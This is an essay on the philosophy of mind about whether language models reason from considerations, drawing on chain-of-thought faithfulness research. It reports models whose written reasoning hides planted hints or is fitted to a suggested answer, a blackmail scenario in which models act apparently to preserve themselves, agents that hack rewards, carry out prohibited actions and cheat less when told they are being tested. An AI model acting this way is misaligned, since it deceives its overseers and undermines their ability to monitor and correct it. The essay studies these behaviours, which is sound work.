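Many philosophers think that Dennett attributes beliefs too freely. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Dennett himself observed that we can call some apple trees cautious about concluding that it is spring. He illustrated the problem with the lectern in front of him. If we said that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we would correctly predict that it won't move.

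Dennett answered that we learn nothing new about the lectern by attributing beliefs to it, since we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. But people differ in what they already know. Most of us understand a thermostat more easily if we say it wants the room warmer, while an engineer can understand it without saying so. It would be strange if whether the thermostat has beliefs depended on how much the observer knows.

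The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a similar worry about people, by imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. If they didn't need to treat us as believers, we might have beliefs only for observers as limited as we are. Dennett used the example to argue that beliefs are more than a product of our ignorance, because the Martians would miss something real. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they might not notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, since all of them are ways of ordering the shares.

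This gives us a better test for the classifier than asking whether talking about beliefs happens to help someone. The pictures it labels "cow" differ in millions of pixels, so there is a real pattern that someone tracking single pixels would miss. But all the pictures share a green texture, which an engineer can describe without mentioning beliefs. In the shares example, the only common feature is what people want and believe. So the classifier's pattern is real, but we can find it without the intentional stance.

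The philosopher Ned Block raised a different worry in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins that way and gives the next line. It would talk as well as a person, and we could predict it just as successfully from the intentional stance. Block thought it would have no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

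Nobody could build such a lookup table. If a questioner typed only 100 words and had ten sensible choices for each, the table would need 10^100 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Dennett argued that even small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply the complexity of its design. He inferred that the brain must rely on compact principles that extend to new cases. If he is right, any system we meet that can talk sensibly about any topic is not a lookup table, so its conversation is good evidence that it does more than look up replies. Block could agree with all of that, because he was asking whether good conversation is what having a mind *consists in*, and a machine nobody could build can still serve as a counterexample to that claim.

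A small version of Block's machine could be built. It could be a larger cow classifier that relies on grass and has also memorised the 200 training pictures where grass gives the wrong answer. On the training set, all its answers would fit the description "it looks for cows". But it would be using only a shortcut and a list, and new pictures of cows on beaches would reveal this. Block's machine can't be tested this way, because no conversation is new to it. Anyone who thinks that the machine still has no reasons for its replies must hold that having a reason depends partly on how an answer is produced, and not only on the pattern of answers.

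## Does the answer change when a model writes out its reasoning?

If having a reason depends partly on how an answer comes about, it would help to see more of the process. The cow classifier labels a picture without producing any intermediate steps we can read, but a language model can write a page of working before it answers. Researchers call this text its chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

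A model's written reasoning often contains considerations that favour an answer, which makes this the strongest case for deviant reasoning. The cow classifier had no obvious reason that could affect its output in the wrong way, but the imaginary beam model did, because its last stage worked on an earlier stage's draft. Language models also work on their own drafts, since they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculate each from all the text so far. Good considerations in that text may therefore affect the answer through their content or through some other property of the text.

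### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples whose options had been reordered so that the right answer was always A. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that this and similar tricks systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned the tricks.

A person sitting such a test might well spot the pattern and use it. If the right answers are spread randomly over four letters, the chance that eight in a row are A is 1 in 65,536, so the pattern is good evidence about where the examiner puts the answers, though not about the subject of the question. A model could in principle reason from the pattern, or it could just favour the letter it has seen eight times in a row.

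In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions for two reasoning models. Some hints were open suggestions, while others were hidden in places like the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

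Young repeated the test with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among types of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

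How often a model mentions a hint is only indirect evidence of the role the hint played. Someone who chose a wine by its price may not admit it, and a model may mention a professor's opinion but base its answer on something else. Young's keyword search provides more useful evidence. It found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the search is accurate, the working text usually included the hint, so the hint could at least have served as a premise.

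### Four things a hint can do

Suppose a model has to say whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney or (B) Canberra. Left alone, it answers B. When someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is A", it answers A. At least four different processes could have produced this change:

- The model writes that a professor probably knows, and concludes A from that.
- The text never mentions the professor, but the network treats the professor's opinion as evidence for A.
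- The hint fixes the answer as A, and the model then writes a case for it, perhaps that Sydney is the largest city.
- The model starts from considerations of its own, and the hint diverts the process somewhere between them and the answer.

If a model can have reasons at all, it reasons from the hint whenever it treats the professor's opinion as evidence, even if it doesn't write this down. The conclusion is false, but a professor's opinion is usually worth considering. Written reasoning that leaves out the professor is misleading, but the answer is still based on the professor's opinion.

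When the model fits its text to an answer it already has, the remark about Sydney's size did not lead to the answer. This rules out deviance, which requires the remark to lead there by a wrong route. Whether the model reasoned to its answer depends on how the hint fixed it. If the model treated the professor's opinion as evidence, it reasoned from the hint and added an argument that played no part in reaching the answer. If any sentence mentioning the letter A would have boosted that answer just as much, the cause was non-rational, however good the argument looks.

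Diversion is harder to classify, because it matters where the hint enters the process and whether the considerations favoured the answer that came out.

### Working backwards from 4

The clearest example of fitted text comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took when asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, a calculation it couldn't do internally. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4.

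Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 was close. But the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggestion also changed the written working so that it ended at the new number.

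For comparison, the model was also asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate. It took the square root of 64 and got the right answer whatever the user suggested. When the user didn't suggest an answer for the cosine, the model apparently guessed and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

The step from 4 to 0.8 is sound arithmetic, so the model was doing something that looks like inference. A student who trusts the answer in the back of the book could reason in the same way that the cosine must be 0.8. Claude may have treated the user's answer as reliable, or it may just have been producing whatever working would end at 4. To tell which, the researchers would have had to vary how reliable the suggestion seemed, for example by having the user admit that 4 was a guess, but they changed only the number. They also couldn't see why the model attended to the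 suggestion, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Other experiments suggest that models often settle on an answer before they write anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small language models tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained probes on the models' internal activity just before the text began. On most tasks, a probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. The exception was logical deduction, where the figure was 69% to 88%. Writing out the steps generally helped the models most on that task.

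An early answer needn't come from a shortcut, since anyone who knows the capital of Australia has the answer before they start explaining it. But Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' activity towards the wrong answer while the models were writing. Some models then wrote false premises to support that answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the wrong conclusion didn't follow from them.

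The push gave the model no reason to believe anything, so it is a clear case of a non-rational cause. Even so, a model that has written that Messi plays basketball may infer from this that he could have shot a free throw, much as a driver at dusk brakes for a plastic bag he mistakes for a dog. The conclusions that didn't follow from the written reasoning are better evidence that the push bypassed the text. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may just have forced that last word. In the one reasoning model they tried, pushing rarely changed the answer.

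In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for planted hints inside models whose written reasoning didn't mention them. In one example, a probe identified the option the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the text. The accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. But probes could also recover the hinted option when the model had not followed the hint, so this pattern doesn't establish that the hint determined the answer and the model returned to it after writing its case.

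They had more success predicting, before the model wrote its first word, whether a hint would change its answer. Given one case where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, their probes scored the first higher between 65% and 82% of the time. These predictions are imperfect enough that writing out the reasoning could still substantially affect the answer.

### How a hint can bend the writing

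In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 questions on which a hint made a reasoning model at least ten percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence under the same question without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

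The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the text was pasted in. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The hint seemed to affect many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

This probably isn't deviance, though it looks as if the written considerations start a process that the hint then diverts. It resembles the case of the juror whose anger made the prosecution's evidence look stronger, and who then decided by the evidence as she saw it. If the hint affected only which considerations the model wrote down, and the model gave its answer because of those considerations, then the answer was based on them. The hint was a cause of bias in that reasoning.

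The experiment also can't rule out that the text was fitted to the hinted answer. A lawyer who is told which side to argue can write a speech that convinces people who don't know this. Similarly, text that a model wrote to fit an answer might lead the same model to that answer when there is no hint. The experiment shows that the pasted sentences can lead to the hinted answer. It doesn't show that they did so in the original run, where the hint was also present and may have been enough by itself.

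Reasoning is deviant only if the considerations favour the answer and help to cause it, but not because they support it. Suppose a model trained on solved questions has learned to answer with whichever letter its text mentions last, because the working in those solutions usually ended with the right option. Asked for Australia's capital, it writes that Parliament sits in Canberra and that Sydney is only the largest city, "which leaves B". It then answers B because B came last. The considerations favour B and led the text to end with it, but the model would have answered A if it had added that option A was shorter. The last letter plays the same role as the hedging in the beam model's draft.

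The case is different when a hint overrules good considerations. A model might write that Parliament sits in Canberra and then answer A because of the professor. The fact about Parliament never favoured A, so it can't be a reason that led to A by a wrong route. The model started to reason towards B, but its answer came from the hint.

### Changing the hint and changing the text

Removing the hint may change the answer under nearly all of these possibilities, so a tester would have to do more to tell them apart. The tester could also discredit the hint, replace the written considerations, or change the text without changing what it supports.

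| What produces the answer | The tester says the cue means nothing | The tester replaces the considerations with a good case for the other answer | The tester changes only irrelevant wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue, as evidence, whether or not the text mentions it | Answer changes | Answer changes if the new case outweighs the cue | No change | Reasoning from the cue |
| The cue, as a mere trigger, with the text fitted to the answer | No change | No change | No change | Non-rational causation |
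| Considerations that the cue helped to select | Little change once they are written | Answer changes | No change | Biased reasoning from the considerations |
| Considerations, but only through the wording they produce | No change | Answer changes only if the relevant wording does | Answer changes | Deviant reasoning |

Real answers may have several of these causes at once, and testers need to choose replacement sentences carefully. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote themselves or took from other texts had little effect when inserted into a model's reasoning. The model's later text often didn't reflect them or quickly overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. A tester who pasted in a clumsy argument for Canberra and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model's written reasoning didn't affect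 its answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes telling a model the correct answer and asking it for convincing steps that lead there. This deliberately produces text fitted to a known answer, which gives researchers a basis for comparison. The model writes the steps because it was asked to, but they are not its reasons for the answer, which it already had.

### Is the text the model's reasoning?

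All of this assumes that a written consideration can be a model's reason. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give grounds to doubt this in *State over Tokens*. They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while something wipes our memory every ten seconds. Between wipes, we can read the board and add one word. We would write whatever helped us continue. We might do several steps in our heads and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

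A language model is in much the same position, because the text is all that carries over from one token to the next. (Models do keep some intermediate results to save time, but they could recalculate them from the text.) If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, the next text is

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. Levy and colleagues call the text a *state*, meaning stored information that lets a calculation continue, and deny that it is an explanation of the calculation.

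Their example is a program that lists the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the first number on the list by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then adds the results. For 42, this is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The program needs the list, but nobody could be sure of the method just from reading the list. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 before using it. Its list would read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well.

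The entries on the list can be reasons even though the list leaves out the method. The 14 doesn't explain how the program got 42, but it is one of the inputs the program used to get it. People's reasons don't describe their thinking either. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has a reason, even if they know nothing about how their brain got from the forecast to the umbrella. A model's frozen weights don't obviously prevent a written consideration from being its reason, either.

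The program that adds 10 is more troubling because anyone who reads 24 on its list and thinks it is calculating with 24 has the wrong premise. If the sentence "Parliament sits in Canberra" were a private code for something else, its English meaning would be as irrelevant to the answer as the meaning of the soprano's words was to the breaking of the glass. The model might still have a reason for its answer, but we couldn't discover it by reading what the model wrote.

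We can test for this by editing the written reasoning. If someone changes the 14 on the ordinary list to 15, the next number should be 44. Similarly, if a sentence works through its ordinary meaning, the answer should change accordingly when the meaning changes, but not when the sentence is only reworded. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on so much human language may make models tend to use words in roughly the ordinary way, though they leave the question open.

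There is some evidence on each side. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts into models' reasoning with instructions to leave out something they would normally mention. One instruction was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another was to avoid him because he was human and the model hated humans. As the title indicates, such insertions affect what models write. But each inserted thought contained both an instruction and a justification, and a model could follow the instruction without being influenced by the justification.

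Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. The models sometimes wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers regenerated the text until such thoughts no longer came up, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect on the decisions. So a statement that reads like the model's motive may have as little influence on its decision as the evidence had on Turri's juror, who ignored it and relied on a coin.

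*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how the model reached its answer. The model may work backwards from an answer, hide information in ordinary-looking text, or reason internally without writing it out. All three make the model harder to monitor, but hidden or internal reasoning could still be good reasoning from the facts of the question.

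### Cheating on purpose

Some models take shortcuts knowingly. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it isn't rare, even among the newest models. As of December 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

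That figure includes cheating whether or not the agent knew what it was doing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. Nobody specifically prompted the tested models to cheat, and some of them evidently recognised the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself and treated them as acceptable.

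If we take this at face value, the agent has the goal of passing the check and represents the trick as a way to do so. The cow classifier has no such goal or representation. The trick is spurious relative to what the designers wanted, but the agent chooses it for a reason, as Clever Hans may have watched heads to get carrots. We can call the agent's choice dishonest, or irrational if it thinks it shouldn't cheat and does so anyway, but neither criticism makes sense for the classifier.

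The concerns a model writes down may not affect what it does, so it helps to check whether its cheating responds to what it stands to gain. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but fewer copied the same cheat when it was labelled "rejected", as we would expect if they wanted their work accepted. However, most agents still copied the rejected cheat, which is hard to explain if they only wanted acceptance. Some of them may have been imitating what was in front of them, like a model that drifts towards A after seeing it eight times.

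In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports a similar test on two of Anthropic's models. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

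An agent that cheats for gain has a reason to stop when it thinks someone is watching. But training could also have taught it to behave well when it sees words like "benchmark", and peralice describes the results as very tentative. A further run could keep the word "benchmark" but remove the reason to behave, by telling agents that the benchmark measures only their speed and that nobody will look at how they did the work.
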